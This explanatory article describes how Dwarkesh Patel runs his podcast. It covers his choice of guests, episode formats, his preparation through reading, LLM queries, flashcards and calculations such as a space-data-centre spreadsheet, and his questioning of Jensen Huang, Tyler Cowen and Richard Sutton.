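# How Dwarkesh Patel prepares and conducts interviews on the Dwarkesh Podcast

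## The show, its guests and its long format

The Dwarkesh Podcast is an American interview show about artificial intelligence, history, science and economics. Its host, Dwarkesh Patel, usually talks with one guest for one to three hours and publishes the interview as audio, video and, for most episodes, a written transcript. His guests include the heads of AI labs (the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind). He also interviews historians, geneticists and mathematicians, some of them little known outside their fields. Patel describes the show on its home page as "Deeply researched interviews", and he typically spends a week or two reading before a recording.

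### From The Lunar Society to a full-time job

Patel started the podcast in the spring of 2020, when he was a nineteen-year-old computer science student at the University of Texas at Austin and his classes had moved online. He was reading *The Case Against Education* and wrote, without an introduction, to its author, Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University. Caplan replied, and Patel asked him for a podcast interview, though he "didn't even have a name for a podcast", as he recalled in Mercury's *The future belongs to those who prepare like Dwarkesh Patel* (2024), a profile on a financial technology company's website. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Bryan Caplan* (2020), an hour-long interview on subjects from open borders to housing regulation, is dated 22 May 2020. Caplan liked it enough to recommend Patel to a colleague, the economist Tyler Cowen, who became the second guest that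 July. Caplan's *My Dwarkesh Story* quotes at length a New York Times profile in which Caplan explains that most interviewers brought him the same ten questions, but Patel "had his own close-reading questions".

The show was first called The Lunar Society, after an eighteenth-century dinner club in Birmingham, England. For several years Patel treated it as something to do until he found a proper occupation. He finished his degree in December 2021 without having applied for jobs. Anil Varanasi, co-founder of the network-equipment company Meter, asked Patel how much he would need to work on the podcast and his blog full time for six months. Patel, who was living with his parents, said $10,000, and Varanasi paid. The New York Times reports that Patel had released one episode at the time, but Patel says it happened around his graduation, when the show had a few hundred listeners. Two more grants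 followed, one from Emergent Ventures, a programme Cowen runs.

Patel kept planning to quit even after he received the grant. In a 2024 progress update on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he wrote that he "was 2 months away from quitting the podcast for 2 years". He had moved to San Francisco and was building demonstrations for a possible software company, but each time he meant to stop, there was one more interview on the calendar that he wanted to do first. Varanasi told him, half joking, that the grant was one of the biggest regrets of his life, because it had kept Patel on a tiny podcast. Advertising changed Patel's mind. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer episode from March 2025, Patel dates the change to the weeks when he was selling advertising spots for an interview with Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, which came out in April 2024. He realized from the price of those spots that the show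 could pay for a full-time editor. During this period he also renamed the show after himself.

The guests in 2026 varied widely. In the first four months they included Elon Musk, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, the mathematician Terence Tao and Ada Palmer, a historian of the Renaissance. From August the show focused more on AI, with five full-length episodes in a row on the subject. Several of them covered recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI systems will do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research faster. Patel returned to recursive self-improvement in four releases in November.

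### How he chooses guests

Many people ask to come on the show, and Patel refuses most of them. He said in the progress update that he chooses guests by whether he would learn a lot from spending two weeks preparing for them, not by whether two hours of conversation would be pleasant. In *AMA* he explained that he wants to enjoy the research because it takes up far more of his life than the recording does.

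The test has little to do with fame, and Patel says his audience cares little about fame either. His standard example is Sarah Paine, a historian at the US Naval War College. He had been reading about the Second World War and military history for months before he thought of making an episode on them. He then asked on Twitter whom to interview, and the writer Tanner Greer recommended Paine. Her first episode, nearly two and a half hours on why dictators keep making the same mistakes, came out in October 2023. According to Patel, the president of her college called it the biggest media event in its history. By the 2024 update she was his most popular guest, and she has since returned seven times, often with a lecture followed by an interview. In *AMA* Patel joked that, by minutes watched, he hosts "the Sarah Payne Podcast where I occasionally talk about AI" (the transcript misspells her name).

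David Reich, who studies ancient human DNA, came below her in Patel's ranking, followed by Zuckerberg and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft. Then came some of Patel's friends who work in AI, followed by the heads of the AI labs. Two of those friends, the researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, recorded a three-hour conversation with him in March 2024 that he expected to be too technical for most listeners. It drew a larger audience than the two episodes before it, both with famous chief executives.

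The ranking is limited evidence for the rule, since Patel gives no audience figures and readers have to take his word for it. Paine's lead does not come from repeat appearances, because she already had it after one episode. But the ranking leaves out failed interviews, which Patel says in the update he does not air. An unknown scholar who freezes on camera therefore takes up two weeks of his time and never appears in the statistics. He admits that the risk of losing this time makes him cautious. He wrote that if he recorded more often, he could take chances on an obscure scholar or an amateur travel writer who might have nothing to say on the day. He also cannot tell in advance who will be the next Paine or Reich. In *AMA*, he advises talking to whoever seems worth the research and treating that as a fair proxy for what listeners will like.

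In January 2026 Patel started paying people to help him find guests. *Hiring scouts to help me find guests* offered $100 an hour for five to ten hours a week of remote work, ideally to graduate students or postdoctoral researchers. He wanted roughly one scout for each of five areas: biology, history, economics, mathematics and physics, and AI and hardware. Candidates had to pitch a guest to apply. Scouts would also put together reading lists to help him prepare.

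The advertisement contains Patel's fullest description of a good guest. He wants a deep expert in at least one field who can also think aloud about questions outside it. He argues that academics often hide that ability in their published work, so it comes out only in conversation, and that someone inside the field will know who has it. He turns down many people who pitch themselves and do important work, because they can talk only about that work. He contrasts them with Jacob Kimmel, a biologist of ageing, who explained why evolution did not select for long life by comparing it to the way machine learning models learn. Reich's appeal, by contrast, was that he showed listeners that human origins, which they had thought were a settled school subject, were wide open. He was also willing to speculate, with caveats, about what his results meant for history. Patel valued the AI researcher Andrej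 Karpathy as an expert with no stake in any company, which let him give an unbiased account of a fast-moving field.

Patel does not hold every guest to that last standard. Reiner Pope, who has appeared twice in 2026, runs the chip start-up MatX. Patel discloses in the episode notes that he is an investor in the company.

Patel has some reason to hurry with older guests. He wrote in 2024 that more than once an elderly scholar he meant to interview "someday" had died before he sent the email. The most recent was James Scott, the author of *Seeing Like a State*. In the same passage, Patel reminded himself to contact Robert Caro, the biographer of Lyndon Johnson and of the New York city planner Robert Moses. Caro's episode came out in October 2026, when he was 91.

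### Pace and length

In 2024 Patel put his average at one interview every other week. Web Directions' *Dwarkesh Podcast* page, which lists the hundred episodes up to 30 October 2026 with dates and lengths, suggests it was closer to one every three weeks, with sixteen full-length conversations that year. The pace then roughly doubled. About thirty came out in 2025, and another twenty-three between early February and the end of October 2026, or one roughly every twelve days. He had predicted something like this increase. He wrote in the update that advertising, editing and logistics, which made up more than half of his to-do list, limited him more than preparation did, and that without them he could manage one episode a week and still have time to write.

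Lengths vary a good deal, as these episodes from 2026 show.

| Guest | Date | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 5 February | 2 h 49 min |
| Dario Amodei | 13 February | 2 h 22 min |
| Terence Tao | 20 March | 1 h 23 min |
| Jensen Huang | 15 April | 1 h 43 min |
| Ajeya Cotra (AI safety researcher) | 1 September | 2 h 20 min |
| Robert Caro | 30 October | 1 h 1 min |

The median full-length episode ran an hour and 43 minutes from February to October 2026, only slightly shorter than the hour and 48 minutes of 2024. Seven conversations passed three hours between April 2023 and April 2025, and two of those passed four, but none in the list has passed three hours since. The longest, with the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, ran four and a half hours. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, talked with Patel for more than three hours in 2023. Patel (2026), in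 *Paul Christiano*, lists his return in November 2026 at 99 minutes.

### Kinds of episode

Most releases are still interviews with one guest. A typical episode page on the show's site opens with a few paragraphs by Patel summarizing the guest's arguments, followed by timestamps for each topic. The full transcript comes next, divided by the same headings, with links to the papers and earlier episodes the speakers refer to. A reader can go straight to one exchange without watching two hours of video.

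In the blackboard lectures, the guest teaches and Patel asks questions as a student would. He outlined the idea in the scouts advertisement, which sought a mathematician to explain a single topic at a board while he interrupted with questions and points of confusion. He thought an ordinary meandering interview was the wrong form for such material. Pope's episode of 22 May 2026 is one of these lectures. In an hour and twenty minutes, it works up from basic logic gates to why different kinds of computer chip, and the human brain, look the way they do.

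Patel has also begun to host guests together. In September 2026 he brought in John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill to argue about how close recursive self-improvement is. Patel (2026) explains in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* that he chose them because they work at comparatively open companies and could give details of what is happening there. In November he paired Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that an explosive feedback loop in AI research would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil put the chance at around 20%. Patel asked each of them to explain the difference. He had planned a debate, but Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the two agreed on much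 more than he had expected, including that either probability was high enough to demand a serious plan.

The narrated essays have no guest, and Patel reads out his own argument. Seven of the thirty releases between February and October 2026 were essays, running from eight to twenty-four minutes. He made one of them, a 24-minute video, from his preparation notes on Caro's biographies and released it the day before the interview itself. A later essay, released on 13 November, was longer, at 44 minutes in the listing at moon.fm, a podcast directory. It explains why he now expects superintelligence much sooner than he did at the start of the year. Eleven days later he and his general manager, Max Farrens, recorded *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, in which they worked through readers' criticisms of the essay.

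For an October episode that fits none of these kinds, Patel spent two days touring Intel's most advanced chip factory, questioned the company's technical leaders there, and added animations to explain the machinery. He called the episode "a totally new format".

### The interview with Gwern Branwen

A published episode can differ considerably from the original conversation, as one interview shows. Gwern Branwen is a pseudonymous writer who argued early that large language models (AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions and write) would keep improving as developers made them bigger. He agreed to talk on the condition that Patel could publish a transcript but no audio or images. They spoke in person for several hours in August 2024. Branwen recounts in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* that they then prepared a text of more than 15,000 words, moving some questions,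 cutting padding and adding links.

Patel wanted a video anyway, since few of his viewers will read a transcript. He tried voice actors, computer graphics and synthetic speech without success. Eventually he re-enacted the edited interview with a friend, Chris Painter, who spoke Branwen's part, and replaced Painter on screen with an animated figure. The video, released that November, runs an hour and 36 minutes. Patel says in his introduction that neither the voice nor the face is Branwen's, but "these are his words".

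So the two men settled on the order of the questions in that episode afterwards, and Patel already knows the answers when he reacts to them on screen. According to Branwen, viewers mostly enjoyed the episode, though a fair number complained that the "AI voice", which was actually Painter's own, sounded robotic.

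## How Patel prepares for an interview

Patel does most of his work on an ordinary episode before he meets the guest. Patel (2026) describes his routine in *How I prep for interviews*, an essay published on Mercury's website on 2 March. He works out what to read and whom to ask, then reads until he finds something he cannot explain. He uses flashcards to remember what he has learned, and tests his understanding by writing or building something. The steps overlap, because he may discover a gap late and return to the reading list.

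### Finding out what to read

Historians and scientists have usually published a lot. Patel looks at the guest's CV, reads their books and papers, and writes down questions as he goes, which takes a long time but little planning. Sometimes he has started reading years before the interview. *Dwarkesh Patel's Quest to Learn Everything*, a 2024 article in the online publication Every, reports that he was already praising Robert Caro's biographies of Lyndon Johnson. He interviewed Caro more than two years later.

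Many guests from the AI industry offer no such trail. One was Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the AI lab Safe Superintelligence. Patel didn't know what the lab was working on. If he had, he could perhaps have found the right papers, but he points out that the interview would then have been less interesting. He also couldn't find a textbook on data centres in orbit, which he wanted to discuss with Elon Musk, so he made spreadsheets and read whatever papers he could find on radiators and on orbits that keep a satellite in sunlight. He finds this stage frustrating because he has to work out how to learn a subject before he can start learning it.

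Patel also learns from experts. He told Mercury in February 2024 that before interviewing Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, he read most of the company's papers from the previous couple of years and talked to a dozen AI researchers. Later that year he persuaded three friends to tutor him: Basil Halperin in economics, Kevin Kiningham in computer hardware and Adam Scherlis in physics. He wrote in the Dwarkesh Podcast progress update that their reading lists were as valuable as the lessons, because a specialist can tell a self-taught learner which papers and textbook chapters matter. He felt he needed this guidance most with new technologies such as solar power and synthetic fuels, which took days or weeks of deliberate study, while he could pick up history by opening a book whenever he was bored.

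Some of this teaching is ongoing. In *AMA*, Patel told Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken that everything on the podcast came from them and a few other people feeding him ideas, in a group chat and in person. He was exaggerating. One drawback of the arrangement is that both men worked at Anthropic, so his sense of which questions matter in AI comes partly from employees of a company whose chief executive he interviews. In 2026, one of these tutorials became an episode with Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis. Dwarkesh Patel introduced it as the one "where my roommate teaches me semiconductors".

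### The gap he found before interviewing Richard Sutton

Patel warns that he can read for a week and then realize he has missed a basic detail that the subject depends on. His example is from 2025, when he was preparing to interview Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by rewarding it for good results instead of showing it the right answer. Patel read for days before noticing that he didn't understand how a reward could change a neural network.

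He did understand the ordinary case. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic, and the adjustable numbers in that chain are its weights. During training, a program compares the output with the right answer and computes the loss, which measures how wrong the output was. Every step from a weight to the loss is a known formula, so the program can work backwards through the steps, a procedure called backpropagation, to calculate how much the loss would change if a given weight were slightly larger.

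A toy network has two weights, 2 and 3, and multiplies its input by both, so an input of 1 gives an output of 6. If the right answer is 5 and the loss is the square of the error, the loss is 1. Raising the first weight to 2.01 makes the output 6.03 and the loss about 1.06. Raising the second weight to 3.01 instead makes the output 6.02 and the loss about 1.04. The first weight has the larger effect on the error, so training lowers it by more. Backpropagation calculates both effects from the formulas, without trying the changes, and can do the same for billions of weights at once.

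In RL, the reward comes from outside the network. Suppose a model writes a program, and a set of tests returns a reward of 1 if the program works and 0 if it fails. No formula connects the weights to the reward through the tests, so, as Patel had noticed, backpropagation cannot work back from the reward.

One standard solution relies on the model giving each possible output a probability and then picking one at random according to those probabilities. Backpropagation can calculate how each weight affects the probability of the chosen output, because that calculation happens inside the network. Training then makes that output more likely if the result was better than usual and less likely if it was worse, by an amount that depends on the reward. Researchers call these policy gradient methods. Patel introduced Sutton on the show as an inventor of them, so the point he had missed was part of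 his guest's own work.

Patel kept studying the question after the interview. In a post from late 2025, he compared how much a model can learn from one example in ordinary training and in RL. Suppose an untrained model has to continue the words "The sky is", and gives "blue" a probability of 0.001%. In ordinary training, it gets the right answer and an exact measure of its error. In RL, it would have to try roughly 100,000 words before reaching "blue", learning from each failed attempt only that the word was wrong.

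The post puts this into two formulas. If the model has probability *p* of answering correctly, seeing the right answer provides −log₂ *p* bits of information. Learning only whether its answer was right provides at most −*p* log₂ *p* − (1−*p*) log₂(1−*p*) bits. When *p* is one in 100,000, the first formula gives 16.6 bits and the second about 0.00018. When *p* is one half, both give one bit, which is why RL works far better on a model that is already fairly good.

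Patel first explained the second formula incorrectly, and he thanks Lukas Berglund for spotting the mistake. The post also mentions a separate problem, that an LLM may have to write tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) before it receives one reward. By July 2026 the figure was often in the hundreds of thousands, according to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026).

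Even after learning the mechanics, Patel did not fully grasp Sutton's position during their interview. About a week after the episode came out, Patel (2025) said in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that he now understood it much better.

### Questions for an LLM

Patel spends much of a working day confused about things an expert would consider basic, and he asks an LLM about them. In the examples he gives in the 2026 essay, he asks why something is true, what he should read about it, or what background he needs for a paragraph that makes no sense to him. A few times a week, something that had confused him becomes clear.

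In July 2024 he had a more elaborate system built around Anthropic's model Claude. He demonstrated it to Dan Shipper, who runs Every. Patel first uploaded books and papers from the guest's field to a Claude project, a workspace that keeps documents available across conversations. He then questioned the model until he understood how the field fitted together. When he thought he had found a flaw in a guest's argument, he discussed it with Claude first to check whether he had "found a blind spot in their thinking" or had misunderstood.

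When an LLM answered one of his questions badly, Patel took that as a reason to ask the guest. While he was preparing to interview David Reich, Claude failed to give a good answer to one question, and he told Every that this made it "all the more interesting" to ask Reich. An LLM has learned from a great deal of published work, so a question it answers badly may be one that the published work leaves open. But the model may also be weak in that field, and Patel has to know enough to recognize a bad answer. As models improve, they will answer fewer questions badly, but those questions should be better ones to ask. He does not mention this rule in the 2026 essay.

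He also told Every that when a book's ideas are timeless, the author's exact words matter less, and an LLM can extract the ideas. This is slightly at odds with his reputation for asking questions that come from close reading, which impressed Bryan Caplan in 2020.

Since 2024, Patel has described going back and forth with LLMs, but no fixed system like the Claude project. In November 2026, a reader doubted that he used AI at work every day, and Patel replied that he did. He added that even GPT-6, OpenAI's current generation of models, could not do his video editor's job.

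### Flashcards

Patel took up spaced repetition after interviewing Andy Matuschak, a researcher who studies tools for learning. The learner writes flashcards, and a program such as Anki or Mochi schedules the reviews. Each time the learner answers a card correctly, the program waits longer before showing it again, perhaps a few days at first, then weeks, then months. If the learner gets a card wrong, it comes back soon. Reviews therefore come at about the time the learner would otherwise start to forget, and an old card takes only a few seconds a year.

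In 2024 Patel had Claude write many of the cards. He gave it parts of Matuschak's advice on writing good questions, along with the text he was reading, and asked for question-and-answer pairs. He said these showed him the points he had to understand before anything else in the text would make sense.

In *AMA*, Patel said the cards mainly helped him while he was still studying a complicated subject. Without them, he felt like a general who captures a hill, retreats the next day and then has to capture it again. Remembering material while preparing matters more to an interviewer than remembering it in five years, because the third paper on a subject is hard to follow if he has forgotten the first.

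Patel started making cards too late for many of his guests. He regrets the episodes he made without cards because he has forgotten what he learned for those interviews. In the 2026 essay, he compares how much he once knew about some subjects with how little he knows now, and calls the loss "kind of tragic". He thinks he has recently become better at remembering, but gives no measure of the improvement.

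### Testing an idea by building it

Once he knows enough about a subject, Patel tries to form what he calls a "hot take", an opinion of his own that connects the evidence. Sometimes he publishes it as a blog post, and sometimes he explains it to a friend. In the 2024 progress update, he wondered whether writing should replace most of his reading. Instead of reading piles of material that might be relevant, he could spend two weeks writing his answer to the most interesting question in the guest's field, then ask the guest to explain why he was wrong. His evidence was that his AI interviews had become far better after he wrote an essay on whether AI would keep improving with scale. By 2026, writing was a regular step in his preparation, but he still did the reading.

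Patel thinks the most useful way to test his understanding is to build what he is studying, because a program will not run if he has only a vague idea of one of its parts. Mercury reports that he programmed a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's LLMs, before an earlier interview with Sutskever. When there is nothing to program, he writes a blog post or makes a spreadsheet instead.

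The spreadsheet for Musk is an example of this. Patel and John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, interviewed Musk together. Afterwards, in February 2026, Patel turned his preparation into a post, *Notes on Space GPUs*. (GPUs are the chips that run most AI.) Musk wants to put data centres in orbit because solar panels there can work continuously, whereas panels on the ground average about a quarter of their peak output. Patel calculated how many launches of Starship, SpaceX's giant rocket, it would take to put 100 gigawatts of computing into orbit, which is about five times the power that AI data centres use worldwide today.

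For every watt the computers use, the satellite needs roughly one watt of solar power and has to get rid of one watt of heat. Space has no air to carry the heat away, so large panels have to radiate it. Patel estimated how many watts each part could handle per kilogram, and the last column below follows from his figures.

| Part | Assumption | Watts per kg | Kg needed per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
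| Solar panels | Somewhat better than the best available, which manage 150 W/kg | 200 | 5.0 |
| Radiators | Aluminium panels at 60°C, weighing 2 kg per square metre | 320 | 3.1 |
| Computers | A 100 kg rack drawing 132 kilowatts, plus 10% for laser links and other overhead | 1,452 | 0.7 |

Together the three parts weigh 8.8 kg per kilowatt. Patel assumes that the frame makes up a quarter of the satellite's total mass, so the whole satellite weighs about 11.75 kg per kilowatt, which works out to 85 watts per kilogram. At Musk's target of 150 tonnes per launch, Starship would carry nearly 13 megawatts. Patel rounds this down to about 10, and gets 100 launches for one gigawatt and 10,000 for 100 gigawatts. To put up 100 gigawatts in a year, SpaceX would have to launch slightly more than one rocket an hour. Without the rounding it would need about 7,800 launches, which is still almost one an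 hour.

Patel tells readers to "Assume all the numbers are wrong". The assumption that matters most is how much power the solar panels produce per kilogram. He notes that most missions today use panels that produce only 30 watts per kilogram. In his formula, those panels lower the whole satellite's output to about 20 watts per kilogram and roughly quadruple the number of launches. Panels that produce 500 watts per kilogram, which some companies are aiming for, would raise the satellite's output to almost 130. The computers hardly affect the weight, but Patel puts the chips at around 70% of a data centre's cost, against 15% for energy, so moving to orbit would save money on one of the smaller items. A reader objected below the post that the 15% covers electricity only once a company has land and permits, and that good sites will become scarce.

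Patel used the calculation in a question to Musk, describing a year of hourly launches and asking what that world would look like. Musk answered that 20 or 30 ships might be enough and that SpaceX was preparing for 10,000 launches a year. Another calculation ruled out an idea Patel had hoped to use, that satellites full of AIs would pass overhead every twelve hours and send down half a day's discoveries at once. He worked out that 100 gigawatts of computing would produce only about 230 gigabytes of text a second, which laser links could send down continuously.

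Musk predicted on the show that within about five years SpaceX would launch a few hundred gigawatts of AI computing annually. *To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026), a later analysis for SemiAnalysis, forecasts that data centres in space will cost the same as those on Earth in the late 2030s, though some could become viable sooner. The forecast date supports Patel's doubts about Musk's schedule, but it does not confirm Patel's figures for panels and radiators.

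He has also paid for experiments, at least for his essays. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, studied why AI models had become better at predicting text between 2019 and 2026. They compared training data and model designs from those years and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. In November 2026 Patel said the computing had cost tens of thousands of dollars, perhaps as much as $100,000. He used the result to defend his essay on recursive self-improvement.

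### Time spent and reading wasted

Patel has given several figures for how long preparation takes.

| Date | Source | Preparation time |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Mercury | "weeks and weeks" for Hassabis; a week for Caplan in 2020 |
| 2024 | Dwarkesh Podcast progress update | two weeks for every guest |
| March 2025 | Patel, in *AMA* | one to two weeks |
| March 2026 | Patel, in the essay on preparation | "about a week" at the start, "a week or two" at the end |

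The figures differ partly because he prepares longer for some guests than others, but his usual preparation time may also have fallen. At his faster pace in 2026, he could not have spent two full weeks on each guest unless he prepared for several at once. None of the figures includes the reading he does before he has a guest in mind, and he said in the progress update that a great episode depends on what he was reading six months earlier.

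Patel told Mercury in 2024 that most of his preparation is not useful because the subject never comes up. But some of the best exchanges came from things he had read at random, so he cannot know in advance which reading to skip. He tries to limit the waste by focusing on the most important parts of an undergraduate course in the guest's field.

This leaves him well short of expertise, and he does not claim to be an expert. He said in *AMA* that learning to practise a field is much harder than learning enough to ask interesting questions about it. According to the 2026 essay, a week or two of effort is usually enough for him to draw insights out of a leading expert, even when he has none of his own.

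## How he questions guests and disagrees with them

In the essay on preparation, Patel writes that the podcast has trained him not to make assertions. He prefers to have the guest make a point first, and then he pushes back on it or asks for clarification. Friends have told him that ordinary conversation with him feels like an interview. He also gets bored quickly and has little patience for vague remarks, so he tries to ask questions specific enough to need a concrete answer.

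### Opening questions and follow-ups

Patel opened *Jensen Huang*, his April 2026 interview with Nvidia's chief executive, by describing how the company works. Nvidia sends a design file to TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, and other companies supply the memory and assemble the machines. He suggested that Nvidia in effect makes software. Investors were valuing software companies lower because they expected AI to make software cheap, and Patel asked whether the same would happen to Nvidia.

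His follow-up questions are usually shorter and ask how something would work. He asked Jensen Huang how Nvidia could keep doubling its sales when AI chips already took up most of TSMC's capacity on one of its most advanced production lines. Huang said that shortages attract investment and that the hardest people to find were plumbers and electricians. Patel replied that doubling chip production every year would take twice as many of the machines that print the finest circuits, and asked where those would come from. Huang said that suppliers could manage it in two or three years once they saw the demand. Patel asked whether Huang went to ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines, to tell it about the demand himself. Huang said he sometimes did, but that if he convinced TSMC, ASML would follow.

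Patel stopped there, saying that other guests had told him the opposite and that he didn't "have the technical knowledge to adjudicate". But he had got Huang to say that no bottleneck in the supply chain lasts longer than two or three years, a claim specific enough to check later.

Patel tends to avoid assertions but still makes many, often attributing them to someone who isn't in the room. For example, he cited his "AI researcher friends" when he suggested that Google's TPU chips might suit AI better than Nvidia's more flexible ones. This lets a guest reject the claim without arguing with Patel, but it also leaves Patel less exposed if the claim is wrong.

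### Jensen Huang on selling chips to China

Patel and Huang spent about 37 of their 103 minutes on whether Nvidia should sell AI chips to China. The US government restricts exports of the most advanced ones, and Huang wants looser rules. Patel said he didn't know what he thought and liked to play devil's advocate. He defended the export controls to Huang, but he had asked Dario Amodei, who supports them, why America and China couldn't both have extremely powerful AI.

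His example was Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had announced days earlier but was holding back because of its skill at hacking. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious security holes, including some in every major operating system and browser. Patel asked whether it would threaten American security if China had the chips to train such a model and run millions of copies.

Huang replied that China already had the chips. He said that Anthropic had trained Mythos on "fairly mundane capacity", and that China makes 60% of the world's mainstream chips and has half the world's AI researchers. He thought the safest course was for American and Chinese researchers to talk and agree on what not to use AI for.

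Patel first addressed the factual part of this answer. Export controls stop China from buying the best chipmaking machines, so its factories are stuck with an older 7-nanometre process. He cited estimates that China has a tenth of America's computing power as a result. China could eventually train a model like Mythos, but American labs would get there first and have time to help companies repair their software. The amount of computing power would still matter after that, because a million AI hackers are more dangerous than a thousand.

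Huang said that China could make up for weaker chips by using more of them, since it has abundant energy and empty data centres that are already powered. When Patel asked how many chips Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, had shipped, Huang said "millions". Patel then said that chips often sit waiting for data, and that the older memory in Chinese chips might deliver it almost ten times more slowly, though he didn't know the numbers offhand. Huang answered that Huawei could link many chips together, and that better algorithms had contributed more to AI than better hardware. Neither man had figures for China's total output, so they never settled how much computing power China could build without Nvidia.

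Huang also argued that developers write software for Nvidia's chips because so many others do. If Chinese labs tuned their free, open models to run best on Huawei's chips, he said, countries that adopted the models would have a reason to buy the chips too. Patel doubted that this would lock anyone in, since Anthropic runs the same models on three kinds of chip. Huang conceded that developers can move a model from one kind to another but said it takes a lot of work.

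Patel then asked Huang how it would be good if a Chinese company built the next Mythos first, and did it on Nvidia hardware. "It's not good," Huang said. "So let's not let it happen." A little later Patel asked how building AI on American technology would prevent such an attack, and Huang said, "There's no guarantee either way." Huang had now conceded that the danger was real and that his own policy might not prevent it.

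Patel's analogies worked less well. He borrowed one from Amodei, about Boeing boasting that it had made the casings for North Korea's nuclear missiles, and then compared computing power to enriched uranium. Huang called the first comparison "lunacy" and the second "lousy", and they argued about the comparisons instead of the chips. Patel did better with a plainer comparison to Tesla and Apple, which had sold excellent products in China without stopping Chinese rivals from catching up. Huang replied that a driver can change car brands overnight, but computing platforms such as x86, the design behind most PC processors, are very hard to replace.

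When Patel offered to move on, Huang said there was no need because he was enjoying the discussion. Patel then pointed out a contradiction. Huang had said that Nvidia would beat Huawei in China because its chips were better, but also that China would do just as well without them. Huang said there was no conflict, since people without a better choice take the only one they have. Patel replied that better chips meant more computing power and therefore better models. Huang first said that Nvidia's chips were better because they were easier to program, then added, "of course we're going to send them compute. So what?"

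Patel asked Jensen Huang to set aside the benefits of selling chips to China and acknowledge that giving China more computing power was a potential downside. Huang never said yes or no, and instead described the downsides of giving up the Chinese market. But he did make his position clearer than it had been at the start, saying that nobody was proposing to ship everything to China and that American customers should get the newest chips first. This was his largest concession, because he had spent much of the half-hour discussion suggesting that the sales would hardly change what China could do.

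Patel missed some chances to challenge Huang. Huang said that America had a hundred times more computing power than anywhere else, which is hard to reconcile with China having all it needs, but Patel didn't question him about it. Near the end, Huang said that Nvidia's latest generation of chips had improved fifty-fold, and that better transistors had contributed an improvement of only about 75%. By those figures, design and software account for the remaining factor of almost 29. This supports Huang's view that old factories need not hold China back. But it also means that Nvidia's designs are very valuable to a country that can't match them, which was Patel's reason for withholding them.

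### How people reacted to the exchange

In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz went through Patel's argument with Huang line by line and praised Patel for pushing. He also thought that Patel "mostly believes the things he is arguing", despite what Patel said about playing devil's advocate. His one tactical criticism was that Patel kept to hacking and model training when he could have said that computing power will matter to a country's whole economy. This let Huang ask why Patel was so fixated on one company's model.

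Mowshowitz also collected other people's reactions. Alec Stapp, of the think tank Institute for Progress, picked out the exchange about China making 60% of the world's chips. That figure counts chips, but what matters for AI is how many calculations they can do. Stapp thought only an interviewer with some technical knowledge could have caught the difference. The economist Alex Imas wrote that Huang had been giving interviews for months and that somebody should have asked him these questions at the start.

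Most of the people Mowshowitz quotes already favoured export controls, and he dismisses the defences of Huang as poor, so the reactions he collected are weak evidence of whether Patel persuaded anyone. Sriram Krishnan, an investor who has advised the White House on AI, suggested that listeners' reactions depended on whether they expected the labs to reach human-level AI soon. The policy writer Dean Ball was disappointed in Huang because he had wanted to hear a good case against the controls, which he thinks almost everyone in AI policy supports. One of Mowshowitz's readers guessed that Huang had a case he couldn't make publicly, which is that China has less reason to invade Taiwan if it can buy chips made there.

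### Tyler Cowen and the experts

Patel interviewed the economist Tyler Cowen on stage for an episode released in January 2025, Cowen's fourth appearance on the podcast. Patel first asked, "Why won't we have explosive economic growth, 20% plus, because of AI?" Cowen answered that government, health care, education and charities make up about half of the American economy and will be slow to use AI. He called this an example of cost disease, in which the slow parts of an economy become more expensive as the fast parts advance.

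Patel objected that barbers become more expensive because workers are scarce and a barber could earn more in a booming industry. He asked why that would still happen if AI supplied a thousand times more workers to every business, including the barbershop. Cowen replied that the principle was broader, and that when one ingredient becomes plentiful, the economy runs short of the others.

Cowen then appealed to authority, saying that neither markets nor Chad Jones, an economist who had spoken at the same conference the day before, predicted explosive growth. He asked who he was to disagree with the experts. "You're an expert," said Patel. Cowen replied that he was siding with another expert. Patel, who had heard Jones's talk, pointed out that the main input to Jones's model is population. AI workers would be roughly equivalent to a tenfold increase in population, and with that increase the model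 predicts explosive growth. Cowen said he didn't agree with the model. With two short remarks, Patel had shown that Cowen accepted Jones's forecast but rejected the theory behind it.

Patel kept testing the limits of Cowen's argument. He asked whether doubling the world's workforce would raise the growth rate, and Cowen wasn't sure that it would. Patel then asked the reverse, whether a tenth of today's population could have built today's economy. Cowen said no, because a shrinking population can destroy an economy even if a growing one doesn't speed it up in proportion. When Patel asked him to name the bottlenecks, Cowen said "Humans" and gestured at the audience.

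They didn't agree, but Cowen did give an estimate. He expects AI to add about half a percentage point to annual growth, which he called an enormous difference over 30 or 40 years. Over that time, it would make the economy about 16 to 22% larger than it would otherwise be, which is roughly the growth Patel imagined in a single year in his opening question. Cowen also said he trusts AI researchers on how capable AI will become, and people who study the spread of technology on how long it will take to matter.

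### Richard Sutton and the meaning of a goal

Patel was less successful in September 2025 with Richard Sutton, who thinks LLMs are a dead end. Patel asked him what people accustomed to LLMs were missing. Sutton said that LLMs only mimic people and have no model of the world, so they can't predict what will happen. Patel replied that predicting the next word is a prediction, and that an LLM learns from its mistakes while it trains. Sutton said the next word was the model's own action and gave it no information about how the world would respond. Patel also said that an LLM's goal is to predict the next word, but Sutton wouldn't call that a goal because it doesn't change anything outside the model.

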